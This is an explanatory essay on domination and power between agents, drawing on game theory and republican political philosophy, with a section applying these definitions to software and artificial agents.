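# Domination between agents: how it is defined, how it arises, and whether unequal influence undermines cooperation

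## What is being asked, and which games are used to study it?

Domination is one agent's control over another that the other cannot effectively check. A common example is an employer who can dismiss staff at will and a worker who has no other way to earn a living. Even if the employer is considerate and has never dismissed anyone, he can end the worker's income whenever he likes, and she can do nothing comparable to him. She therefore has reason to do what he wants before he asks.

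Is this domination, and does it damage the cooperation between the two? Philosophers start from a shared idea of domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes as unconstrained, unjust power that lets agents or systems control the conditions in which others act. They disagree about much else, including whether power counts if nobody uses it, and whether the blame lies with the employer or with a society that left the worker without alternatives.

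Answering the first question does not settle the second. A worker who fears dismissal may turn up every day and work hard, and the firm may benefit greatly. Or she may do the minimum, hide mistakes and put no effort into learning a job she could lose tomorrow. Game theory helps because a writer who uses it must state separately what each agent can do, what it wants and what it ends up with.

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on goals: a person, an organisation, a learning program, or a language model acting in a role. Its preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number that represents an outcome's place in that ranking. A strategy is a plan that specifies a choice for every point at which the agent may have to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium, roughly, as a combination of strategies in which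 no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but not necessarily good. For example, a worker who obeys and an employer who would dismiss her for disobeying can be in equilibrium.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two accomplices leniency for confessing. It fits the workplace just as well. The employer can pay a promised bonus or withhold it, the worker can do the job properly or slack, and each must choose before seeing what the other has done. Paying and working are the cooperative moves; withholding and slacking are defection. With the employer's payoff first, the numbers are:

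| | Worker cooperates | Worker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Employer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Employer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the worker cooperates, the employer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. These are the most common values in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. He gets more by defecting whatever she does, and the same is true for her, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

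According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only his own payoffs for the argument to work. Neither player has to be stronger than the other, since the payoff table is symmetrical. Cooperation can therefore fail between equals, and anyone who claims that unequal power undermines it has to show that it does worse between unequal players than between equal ones.

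Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*, and that the worker cooperates until the employer first defects and then defects for good. An employer who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*). An employer who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating gives the employer at least as high a total whenever *p* is one half or more. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* makes the general point that, under such conditions, conditional cooperation can be individually rational without an outside enforcer.

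The uncertainty about the end matters, at least in theory. If both players know which round is last, they will defect in it, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds. An open-ended game doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma cites a "folk theorem" according to which equilibria exist for every rate of mutual cooperation from none to all. With so many equilibria, an agent with more power may be able to pick the one that suits it. Some strategies, known as extortion strategies, hold the other player to a fixed and unequal share of the gain.

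Cooperation rates vary with the payoffs. The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah ran seven versions of the game with different payoffs, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* reports that cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across them. The rate was lowest in a version where a lone defector won 50, the other player lost 50, and mutual cooperation paid just 1. Results obtained with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 therefore may not carry over to a workplace where one betrayal can ruin somebody.

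The standard game also gives neither player the option to walk away, which matters a great deal for domination. In the "optional" version, each player has a third move, staying out, with a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, say 2. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, since either player can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by staying out, and a rational player takes part only if she expects the other to cooperate. An employer with a queue of applicants has this third move, but a worker with no other job either lacks it or would get so little from it that it is useless to her.

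Three other games come up repeatedly in the research. The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Suppose four players each hold 10 units and decide how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits evenly. A player gets back only half of each unit she puts in, so she does best to keep everything, although each player ends with 20 units if all give everything and 10 if nobody gives. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023) studies a threshold version in which players earn a reward only if their contributions reach a set level. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but players rank the many such equilibria differently because each would like the others to contribute.

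In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, which regrows if they leave enough of it. A player who takes more keeps all of the extra catch, but everyone shares the loss of future fish. The group can therefore exhaust a resource that every member would prefer to preserve.

Chicken is closer to an open contest of wills. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. The first to swerve loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. A driver facing someone who will certainly not swerve does best to swerve, whereas the prisoner's dilemma gives a player no such reason to yield. If neither driver randomises, the game has two stable outcomes, one favouring each driver, and a driver who can convince the other that she will not swerve gets the outcome she wants.

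### Other things that go by the name of dominance

In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. "Dominant" here describes how a strategy compares with the player's other options, not whether one player has power over another.

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is each player's dominant strategy, but mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection. A Pareto improvement can also involve domination in the political sense. When a destitute worker takes a job under a boss who has arbitrary power over her, both may be better off than before.

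Biologists have a third use, which is easier to mistake for domination because it concerns power. In 1922 Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the "pecking order" among hens, in which some birds peck all the others and some are pecked by all. According to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), most researchers now build on a definition from a review by Drews. It makes dominance a feature of repeated hostile encounters between two animals, in which one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance therefore belongs to the pair, and an animal's rank only summarises its position in the network of such pairs.

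Dominance rank in animals differs from domination partly in the evidence for it. Biologists establish rank from observed encounters, whereas an employer who dominates workers without ever needing to threaten them would leave very little to record. Even the animal records are hard to interpret. Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026), in *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, analysed 156 tables of wins and losses and concluded that the usual measures of a hierarchy's structure mainly reflect how much observers had sampled and how often the animals interacted.

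Biologists also distinguish dominance from leverage, two kinds of power that ordinary speech often doesn't separate. The glossary of *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) defines dominance as control over resources that an animal gains and keeps by coercion. It defines leverage as the bargaining advantage of having something that others want and cannot take by force. By these definitions, the employer's power over the worker looks more like leverage, because he has a job that she cannot take by force. For a political philosopher, this would not settle whether he dominates her.

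### Four measures of cooperation

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) observes that when every member of a team receives the same reward, that reward is the only sensible measure of how well the team cooperates. When interests diverge, a single measure is not enough. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) therefore reports four: the group's total reward, the equality of its members' rewards, the sustainability of their harvest, and "peace", the number of steps agents spend untagged by a rival. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language-model agents that share a resource, reports survival, total gain, efficiency, equality and over-use separately. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also warns that a single score can hide high inequality within a group.

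These measures cover much of what one would want to know about the employer and the worker. Neither the 2017 list nor the one in *Cooperate or Collapse*, however, includes whether an agent could have refused. For domination the useful set is slightly different:

- how often the agents cooperate;
- how much they earn together;
- how they divide the gain, meaning what each earns above its payoff without cooperation;
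- whether the weaker agent could have refused.

Adding up payoffs or dividing them assumes that one player's payoffs can be compared with another's, which game theory does not ordinarily assume. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such comparisons are not meaningful, because each player's payoff numbers represent only that player's own evaluations. Analysing the prisoner's dilemma does not require them, since it involves comparing each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. Joint payoff and division do make sense when the payoffs are amounts of something both players can hold, such as money, points or fish. Even then, an equal split of money may be worth far more to the poorer player.

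The four measures can disagree. For example, suppose two hypothetical pairs each play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. The players in the first pair have equal power, and they both cooperate in 80 rounds and both defect in 20. The second pair is a worker and her employer. The worker cooperates in every round, while the employer cooperates in 60 and defects in 40. She accepts this because he would defect for the rest of the game if she ever stopped cooperating. Each player would earn 100 points if both always defected, so a player's gain is their score minus 100.

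| | Equal pair | Employer and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves | 80% | 80% |
| Joint payoff | 520 | 560 |
| Individual payoffs | 260 and 260 | 380 and 180 |
| Gain above 100 | 160 and 160 | 280 and 80 |
| Can the weaker player leave? | Yes, for 2 a round | No |

The two pairs cooperate equally often. The unequal pair earns a higher joint payoff but divides the gain much less equally, with the employer taking 78% of it. A standard equality score would make this gap look small. The 2017 formula subtracts the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality, from 1 and gives the unequal pair 0.82, where 1 is perfect equality. But with two players the score cannot fall below 0.5, even if one of them takes everything, and it is calculated from total payoffs rather than from the gain, which is what matters here.

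As the last row shows, the worker accepts her terms because she earns 180 under them and would earn about 100 if she refused. If she could leave for a job worth 2 a round, she would earn 200 there, and the employer would have to offer her more or lose her. The members of the equal pair can leave for such a job but would not, since they already earn 260.

Compliance is cooperative behaviour that results from another agent's power to make refusal worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes a case without any threat, in which an employee who has seen her boss fire other people does whatever he tells her for fear that she will be next. An observer who counts cooperative acts will score her as highly as a willing colleague, and perhaps higher, so a high rate of cooperation is weak evidence that unequal power does no harm.

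The line between cooperation and compliance is not perfectly sharp. A penalty alone doesn't distinguish them, because equals in a repeated game also keep each other cooperating through the threat of retaliation. Better signs are whether each agent can penalize the other, and whether the agent would stay if it had a reasonable alternative. The second test can mislead, because an agent may turn down a better offer if another agent has shaped its preferences or beliefs.

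## When does one agent dominate another?

The considerate employer could dismiss his worker tomorrow and never has. Philosophers disagree about people like him, and they argue largely by way of examples. Five cases separate the main definitions well:

- a slave owner who has the law behind him but leaves his slave entirely alone;
- a mugger who points a gun at a stranger in a park, in a country where the police would arrest him if they could find him;
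- a loving parent who could hurt a small child and never would;
- two gunslingers, equally fast and equally well armed, in a town without law;
- the people on a busy street, who between them could overpower any one passer-by.

### Power that nobody uses

Most other writers amend or attack the definition given by Philip Pettit, who helped to revive the Roman republican idea that a free person is one without a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) first defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes in the choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of this. An agent dominates the person in that choice if it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will.

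An agent can dominate another without using its power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because he permits it. A slave with a lazy owner depends on permission in the same way across his whole life.

Some choices matter more than others, so Pettit adds a threshold. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that people in her society need to live well, such as where to live, whom to associate with and which contracts to enter. She has enough protection when she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Pettit also requires the stronger agent to know about its power, because an agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere cannot use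 them at will. The weaker agent may be unaware of that power and discover it only years later.

Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher, thinks that a definition like this makes far too many people dominators. A strong man could overpower his neighbours, a persuasive one could talk the gullible out of their savings, and a carer who cleans a wound could infect it instead. She would therefore restrict domination to actual or attempted arbitrary interference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Eva Kittay, who writes about care and dependency, holds that power over a dependant becomes domination only when the stronger party abuses it by violating moral standards or sacrificing the dependant's best interests. Both definitions are intended to exclude the loving parent, and both do.

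Friedman's definition also excludes cases it should include. Under it, a slave owner who never interferes does not dominate his slave. Nor, as Victoria Costa has objected, does a violent husband dominate a wife who always manages to flatter him or keep out of his way. This is a serious defect for anyone studying cooperation. A worker who obeys before her employer asks gives him no occasion to interfere, so a definition that requires interference is most likely to miss domination where fear is most effective.

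The political theorist Ian Shapiro gives a more awkward example, a school bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but who, as everyone knows, beats up only the black ones. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much, and Shapiro concludes that a capacity to interfere only makes domination possible. But the black children may have two complaints, one that the white children share, which is being in the bully's power, and another that they suffer violence or expect it every day. Pettit allows for this by separating two reasons to worry about a powerful agent: the likelihood that it will interfere, which varies, and the fact of being in its power, which remains however small that likelihood becomes.

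### The mugger and everyone around him

Pettit's definition runs into difficulty when the power lasts only a few minutes. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, asks whom a gunman in a park dominates. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is no longer distinct from interference. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, that includes a man sunbathing on the grass who hasn't noticed him. Pettit's awareness condition narrows the group to people the gunman has seen, but it is still odd that visitors would move in and out of domination as they step behind trees.

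Gädeke responds that a capacity to interfere counts as domination only if it is robust, meaning that social norms and practices sustain it. An ordinary mugger threatens everybody but doesn't dominate them, because his capacity depends on luck. If somebody came along, he would have to run. Now suppose he lives in a society that tolerates or even encourages robbing women, where passers-by and the police ignore it. There he dominates the women he has noticed. He doesn't dominate the men, although he could overpower them too, because the authorities would punish him for it.

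On this account, domination always involves more than two parties, except perhaps when two people are alone on an island. The people who look away, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, do not dominate the victim themselves, but the robber's position depends on them.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Gädeke's view. A man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave owner, and could beat the owner to death for refusing to hand over his money. For the moment he has uncontrolled power over the owner, yet calling him the dominator seems perverse when any sheriff could return him in chains. Pettit nonetheless holds that a person with little power in general can dominate somebody for as long as an opportunity lasts. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a full description of the scene would include both the man's brief power over the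 owner and the power that the owner's society has had over the man since his birth. Gädeke reserves the word "domination" for the second kind of power because otherwise a theorist would analyse racism and sexism in the same terms as ordinary crime.

Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, argues that the norms can't dominate anyone by themselves, without a dominator. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry quotes his example, in which a country's property law allows people to own other people, but there are no slaves yet. Later, traders import some, and later still the owners repent and free them. Lovett expects us to agree that domination exists only in the middle period. The law made it possible before then, but nobody had a master.

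The story is less convincing when the victim is already there. A woman looking for work has no boss today, but she will starve unless she finds one, and any boss she could find would be able to dismiss her at will. Nineteenth-century labour republicans called this domination, and Gädeke would call it systemic domination if it reflects norms that deny people like her an equal standing. Jaarte applies the same idea to governments, which depend on investors who could move their capital abroad. No single agent or organised team holds that power over the state, so he attributes the domination to a "diffuse collective".

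Pettit can accept most of the facts in these cases. In his terms, the job-seeker is at risk of domination, and she has a complaint against the state for leaving her at risk, even if nobody has wronged her. The remaining dispute is partly about labels. When we ask how two particular agents treat each other, it helps to reserve "domination" for the relation between them and to treat laws, markets and norms as sources of the power, as long as we also examine those sources. Most of the employer's power over the worker, for example, comes from the state of the job market.

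### What counts as a check?

Almost everyone agrees that some power over others is harmless, such as a judge's power to send people to prison or a friend's power to change your mind. A definition of domination has to distinguish these from a slave owner's power, and the proposed definitions differ on how power must be restrained to be harmless.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's 2010 theory holds that one agent dominates another when three conditions hold. The weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning that she would be a good deal worse off if she left. The stronger party must have more power than she has. And there must be no effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone involved, that reliably constrain that power. A worker who could move to an equally good job doesn't meet the first condition, so her employer hardly dominates her, even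 if he has a bad temper.

The third condition has drawn the most criticism, because it does not depend on who writes the rules. Lovett imagines a group that rules everyone else for its own benefit. Its subjects cannot challenge it, so they ask only that it put its privileges in writing and let independent judges enforce them. The group agrees, since the rules all favour it. In Lovett's view, the group's domination shrinks even though its oppression continues. He was prepared to say that apartheid might in principle have ceased to be domination if officials had followed explicit rules strictly enough.

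That claim is partly right, although it sounds outrageous. Suppose a rule allows the employer to dismiss the worker only after she has been late three times. She now knows how to keep her job, and she can disagree with him about football or politics without fear. If the employer could rewrite the rule whenever he liked, it would not reliably constrain him, and Lovett would agree. The hard case is a rule that he can't change because an association of employers wrote it.

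In *Re[Public]an Reasons*, Christopher McCammon argues that domination takes more than the capacity to interfere. It requires "impositional" power, which is enough power to make refusing worse than cooperating, across a wide range of things that cooperation might mean. This power becomes domination to the extent that its holders use it in "deliberative isolation", guided only by their own sense of what is best. Lovett is therefore right about the individual employer, who is less isolated under the association's rule because he no longer decides alone when to dismiss. His critics are right about the employers as a group, who remain as isolated as before and may become more so, since the workers had no part in writing the rule.

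Pettit answers that the people subject to a power should share control over it. Laws protect the worker against her employer, but citizens then need a way to control the state that makes the laws. They can't each dictate what it does, so Pettit asks only that they share control equally enough that the losers in any decision have good reason to attribute it to bad luck. If the government builds a prison next to your house, you should be able to believe that a fair procedure happened to go against you, and that no official was targeting you.

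Ingham and Lovett (2022), in *Domination and democratic legislation*, doubt that democratic control removes domination entirely. They argue that giving anyone authority to legislate, even democratically, always creates a new opportunity for domination, but they think republicans can still defend democratic procedures. If they are right, democratic control can limit domination but not eliminate it, and a legislature has to justify the new power it creates by the private power it restrains.

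Theorists also disagree about whether recognising domination requires moral judgements. Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, thinks it does. He defines power as one agent's capacity to motivate another to think or do something she otherwise would not have. A mathematics teacher who demonstrates a new method uses this power innocently. Power becomes domination when its holder denies others their right to ask for justifications, and to offer their own, as equals. A gangster who collects protection money at gunpoint does this, because what the shopkeeper thinks is reasonable no longer affects the outcome.

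Such a theory is attractive partly because it can identify domination where people have come to accept the values that keep them down. But nobody can apply it without first settling what rights people have. Pettit and Lovett want a definition that relies on facts about who can do what to whom, with what consequences, and who could stop them. Pettit complains that critics misread him on this point, because by an arbitrary power of interference he means one that nothing checks, whether or not anybody would use it for arbitrary ends. His theory still relies on values in places, since deciding which liberties are basic, how much protection is adequate and what an equal share of control would be seems to require a view about what people owe one another. It is easier to describe a power relation without moral premises than to judge without them that it is bad enough to complain about.

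### Can equals dominate each other?

Until recently, republicans assumed that a dominator has more power than the agent it dominates. Andreas Schmidt challenged this in 2018 with the example of two equally matched gunslingers. Whichever draws first can permanently end the other's choices, and no law or custom restrains either of them. Each is at the other's mercy, which Schmidt calls mutual domination. Schmidt persuaded Lovett, who had dropped the requirement of unequal power by his 2022 book.

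MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, uses a similar Wild West, in which everyone can kill everyone else with impunity, to show that "domination" can mean two things. Everyone in the town is dominated if domination is arbitrary power, but no one is if it is an unjust imbalance of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacRae favours the second definition because the complaint against slave owners, patriarchs and tyrants was always that they stood above other people. Gädeke reaches a similar conclusion by considering the victim. Giving a gun to a woman in the sexist society would not make her the mugger's equal, because his advantage never came from the gun alone.

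Niko Kolodny goes further and would replace domination with subordination, the evil of ranking below another person. As Pettit presents the view, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party exercises it or welcomes having it, or the weaker party submits to it. Such power is also less objectionable if it is brief or easy to escape. Pettit applies the view to Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Torvald could end her subordination by being thoroughly well disposed and regretting his power. Nora might end it by becoming defiant, in which case she would be partly to blame if she didn't. Neither change of attitude would take away his legal power over her, which counts against replacing domination with subordination.

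The two readings that MacRae separates have very different implications for cooperation. On a broad reading of Schmidt's view, the threat of retaliation that keeps equals cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a mild form of mutual domination. So if mutual vulnerability counts as domination, some domination supports cooperation. The claim that unequal power undermines cooperation is about the gap between what each agent can do to the other. Evidence about the effects of mutual vulnerability doesn't settle that claim, or vice versa.

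### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the five cases. Pettit and Gädeke have given verdicts on the mugger case, and Lovett has given one on the equal power case. Many of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and the writers might contest some of them.

| | Slave owner | Mugger | Loving parent | Gunslingers | People on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
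| Pettit | Yes | Yes | Yes without laws to protect the child; far less with them | Yes, unless the other's gun counts as a check | No, unless they know they would back one another |
| Lovett | Yes | Yes | As for Pettit | No in 2010, yes in 2022 | No, unless they are poised to act together |
| McCammon | Yes | Probably, while the gun is out | Depends on who else has a say | Probably not, since neither can count on getting his way | No |
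| Friedman | No | Yes | No | Only if one attacks or threatens | Only if they act |
| Kittay | Only if owning a person is already abuse | Yes | No | Only if one attacks or threatens | Only if they act |
| Gädeke | Yes | No | Depends on the child's standing in law and custom | Not mutually | No, unless norms mark the person as a target |
| Forst | Yes | Probably | Depends on whether anyone can demand reasons for the child | Unclear | No |

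Any theory of domination has to get slavery right, and some philosophers reject a theory that fails to explain it. Slavery is a strong reason to define domination as having a capacity rather than exercising it, since Friedman's definition misclassifies slavery and Kittay's classifies it correctly only when supplemented. The mugger is a much weaker test, because people who agree on every fact about him still disagree about whether to call it domination.

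### If everyone dominates everyone

The people on the street pose a serious problem for the capacity view. Keith Dowding pointed out in 2011 that, whoever you are and whatever you want to do, some group of other people could stop you by joining forces. If that ability is enough for domination, everyone is dominated all the time and no government could change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dowding called this the coalition problem, and treats it as one form of the wider worry about "cheap domination", where the concept is so broad that it no longer identifies an injustice.

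One reply is that a collection of people is not yet an agent. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List argued that a group dominates only if it has shared beliefs and intentions on which it can act. Students who all dislike their professor don't dominate him, even though they could in theory drive him out of the room. They would dominate him if they agreed to drive him off campus after the next surprise quiz.

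Thomas Simpson found a weakness in this. Republicans also say that citizens can keep their government in check, but citizens are not organised in that way. Protesters fill the streets without a common plan, because some event gives them the same aim. If a "team" this loose has enough power to control a state, it should have enough to dominate a professor, so the problem returns.

Lovett's answer is the latent team, a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to support him, whereas a student who charges at the lectern can expect to be alone. In a similar example from Pettit, the hostile racists who fill a café dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him in telling her to leave.

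A small calculation shows why the expectation matters so much. Suppose it takes all five students in a seminar to drive the professor out. Each would gain 1 if he left, and would lose 3 by joining an attempt that failed. A student who thinks the other four will all join with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) from joining and nothing from staying out, so she joins only if *p* is above three quarters. If she expects each of the four to decide independently, she has to be about 93% sure that each one will join. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria. The students have the same strength and the same opinion of the professor in both, but different beliefs about one another.

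The latent team therefore answers Dowding, since most of the coalitions that could form on a street are stuck in the first equilibrium and would stay there. But it also makes domination by groups sensitive to what people expect. A speech or a rumour can create it overnight, and a group can come close to the threshold without crossing it. Kolodny raises the related objection that if people would gladly gang up on you and just haven't realised they could, their ignorance protects you poorly and probably won't last. Pettit grants that it may not. In that case, he says, domination is likely to arise, which is worth worrying about, but it has not arisen yet.

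Simpson and Kolodny also asked who controls the citizens once they can control the state, since citizens could seemingly dominate any individual just by lifting their restraint on the government. Pettit replies that citizens have ready-made plans for checking officials, such as elections and lawsuits, but no plan for jointly ceasing to do so. Similarly, drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road can't thereby coordinate an attack on cyclists. This reply works as long as the plans can only be used to check officials. But voters can use an election to support a party that promises to persecute a minority, so much depends on the constitutional limits that Pettit also wants.

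For individuals rather than groups, the usual reply is to count only what people can do without penalty. A parent who would go to prison for beating a child lacks the relevant power, even if he is strong enough to do it. Feminist writers have good reason to like this reply because it explains how laws against domestic violence reduce domination in the home. Gädeke objects that penalties only make abuse less likely. If that is enough to end domination, being free of domination just means being unlikely to suffer interference, which is the view Pettit set out to reject.

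Her objection has force, but it matters why a beating is unlikely. The slave is unlikely to be beaten because his owner is kind, which could change with the owner's mood, whereas the child is unlikely to be beaten partly because the parent would face the police whatever his mood. Republicans have always said that outside restraints on the powerful reduce domination and that self-restraint doesn't. They can admit that outside restraints only lower probabilities, and that some criminals will ignore them, without treating the owner's kindness as the same sort of restraint. They do have to give up the idea that domination is all or nothing, but few of them hold it.

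### Applying the definitions to artificial agents

Much of this theory concerns persons and their dignity, but its central terms do not require either. For Pettit, a system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He uses this definition to show that a town council or a team of lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim can dominate people. The definition does not mention consciousness or moral status, so a learning program or a language model acting in a role could also meet it.

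The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible case of domination without a dominating agent: warehouses in which software sets the workload and cuts the hours of staff who fall behind, and the staff can't contest the result. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry recounts a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt, in which a legislator programs automatons to hold down one part of the population, makes them impossible to reprogram, and dies. The dead legislator is no longer an agent, the favoured population can't control the machines, and Blunt assumes that the machines are too simple to be agents, so the domination can be attributed only to the system. More capable machines would be agents, and on Pettit's definition they would themselves be dominators. Even if the warehouse software isn't an agent, the firm that installed it and can switch it off may be the dominator.

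Several conditions apply to programs with little change. We can test whether a program is able to remove, replace or misrepresent another's options, and whether it can make refusing worse for the other than cooperating, as McCammon requires. We can answer Lovett's question about how much an agent would lose by leaving from the payoffs alone. The awareness condition takes more interpretation. If a program could cut off another's access to a shared resource but its decision-making does not represent that possibility, it seems to have what Pettit calls a material power, but not yet a power to interfere at will.

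The parts that presuppose standing are harder to apply to programs. Forst's right to justification, Kittay's best interests, Gädeke's equal status and Pettit's basic liberties all require somebody to whom others owe something. Pettit assumes that domination matters only insofar as its victims are natural persons. A program may therefore be in the weaker position in every descriptive respect, because another agent controls its options and it cannot refuse, but whether this wrongs the program remains an open question. A person in the same position has a complaint, whether her dominator is a human being, a company or a machine.

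Checks on power don't depend on moral status either. A limit that a program cannot alter restrains it from outside, much as the law restrains a parent. But whoever wrote the limit can presumably change it, and so has a power over both agents that also needs a check.

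## How can power and dependence be measured in a game?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the employer can hurt the worker by withholding her bonus, and she can hurt him by slacking. We need a measure to say which of them has more power over the other, and social scientists have proposed several since the 1950s.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl held that one agent has power over another to the extent that it can make the other act differently than it otherwise would. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, reports that Dahl turned this into a number by subtracting one probability from another. Suppose the worker stays late on 90% of the evenings when her employer asks her to and on 20% of the others. His power over that choice is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Then suppose she is so afraid of losing her job that she stays late on 90% of evenings whether he asks or not. The difference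 is now zero, although he has, if anything, more power over her. To measure the effect of her fear, we would have to compare her behaviour with what she would do if he couldn't dismiss her, which nobody can observe.

*A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) quotes Dahl's definition alongside two later ones from economists. According to one of these, from *On the Concept of Power in Economics* (Bardhan, 1991), A has power over B if A can alter the game (its preferences, strategies or information) so that B's equilibrium outcome changes. By this definition, the frightened worker's employer has power over her because he could change her outcome, even if he never does. But so does a colleague who tells her about a better job, because that information leads her to work elsewhere.

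Samuel Bowles and his co-authors (1998) offered a narrower condition, which they described as sufficient for power. A must be able to affect B's actions in ways that serve A's interests by imposing or threatening sanctions, and B must be unable to do the same to A. Neither the colleague nor the two evenly matched gunslingers meet this condition. Of the three definitions, it comes closest to domination, but it leaves out whether anyone can stop A, so it covers both a tax office whose every decision can be appealed and an employer who answers to nobody.

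### Whose interests does a move serve?

Grossi and Turrini (2011), in *Dependence in games and dependence games*, say that player i depends on player j for an outcome if j's move in that outcome is the best one for i, given everyone else's moves. In a prisoner's dilemma between an employer and a worker, cooperating means that he pays and she works. When both cooperate, each makes the move that is best for the other, so each depends on the other. When both defect, each does what is best for himself or herself instead, so neither depends on the other.

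Grossi and Turrini illustrate the idea with a story about two horsemen competing for $100, which will go to the owner of the slower horse. Both hold back, and the race never finishes. Then a passer-by tells them to swap horses, and each rides the other's horse as fast as he can so that his own will lose.

Grossi and Turrini prove that the players' dependences in an outcome form closed loops that include everyone if and only if the outcome would be an equilibrium under some reshuffling of who controls whose moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if the employer and the worker chose each other's moves, each would make the other cooperate. People can rarely hand over control like this, but they can trade favours, and a loop shows where a trade is possible. A loop can include several people, with the first helping the second, the second helping the third, and the third helping the first.

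The definition gives a strange result for exploitation, however. Suppose the worker does her job and the employer withholds the bonus. Both moves serve him, so by this definition he depends on her and she doesn't depend on him. In ordinary speech she is the dependent one, because his choice left her with 0 when she could have had 3. Grossi and Turrini's relation identifies who receives a favour in a particular outcome. To measure how vulnerable someone is, we have to compare outcomes, including those in which the other player is unkind.

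### Replacing a player's preferences

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, compare outcomes. They imagine a military alliance of three countries, one hawkish, one dovish and one moderate, that agrees on a measured response to an attack. The moderate country may have got its way, or the other two may have compromised and left it no say. The agreement alone doesn't show which happened, so Görlach and Motz ask how it would have changed if the moderate country had been hawkish or dovish.

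To calculate the power of player n, they take another player m with different preferences and compute:

(n's payoff as things are − n's payoff if n had m's preferences) ÷ (n's payoff if everyone had n's preferences − n's payoff if everyone had m's preferences)

Every outcome here is valued by n's real preferences, and the result is averaged over all such players m. The denominator is the effect the swap would have if n were a "local dictator", a player who, given what the others want, has as much influence as all the players together. A local dictator therefore has a power of 1, while a "null player", whose preferences never make any difference, has a power of 0.

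Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only formula that satisfies five axioms. Two of them fix those values for null players and local dictators. The other three require that:

- adding further hypothetical preferences to the analysis doesn't change anyone's power;
- power in a lottery over comparable games is the average of the power in each;
- an effect of a given size indicates more power if a smaller change in preferences produced it.

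In one example, three patient players must choose a point between 0 and 1. Their favourite points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and each player's payoff is 1 minus the distance between the chosen point and her favourite. Player 1 makes an offer to player 2, who can accept it or bargain with player 3 instead. Players 2 and 3 would meet halfway, at 0.75. Player 2 therefore accepts an offer of 0.25, which gives her the same payoff, and player 1 gets a payoff of 0.75.

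If player 1 had shared player 2's preferences, the outcome would have been 0.5, which is worth 0.5 under his real preferences. The formula gives (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If he had shared player 3's preferences, the outcome would have been 0.75, which is worth 0.25 under his real ones, and the formula gives (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.5. Player 1's power is therefore 0.5, and so is player 2's.
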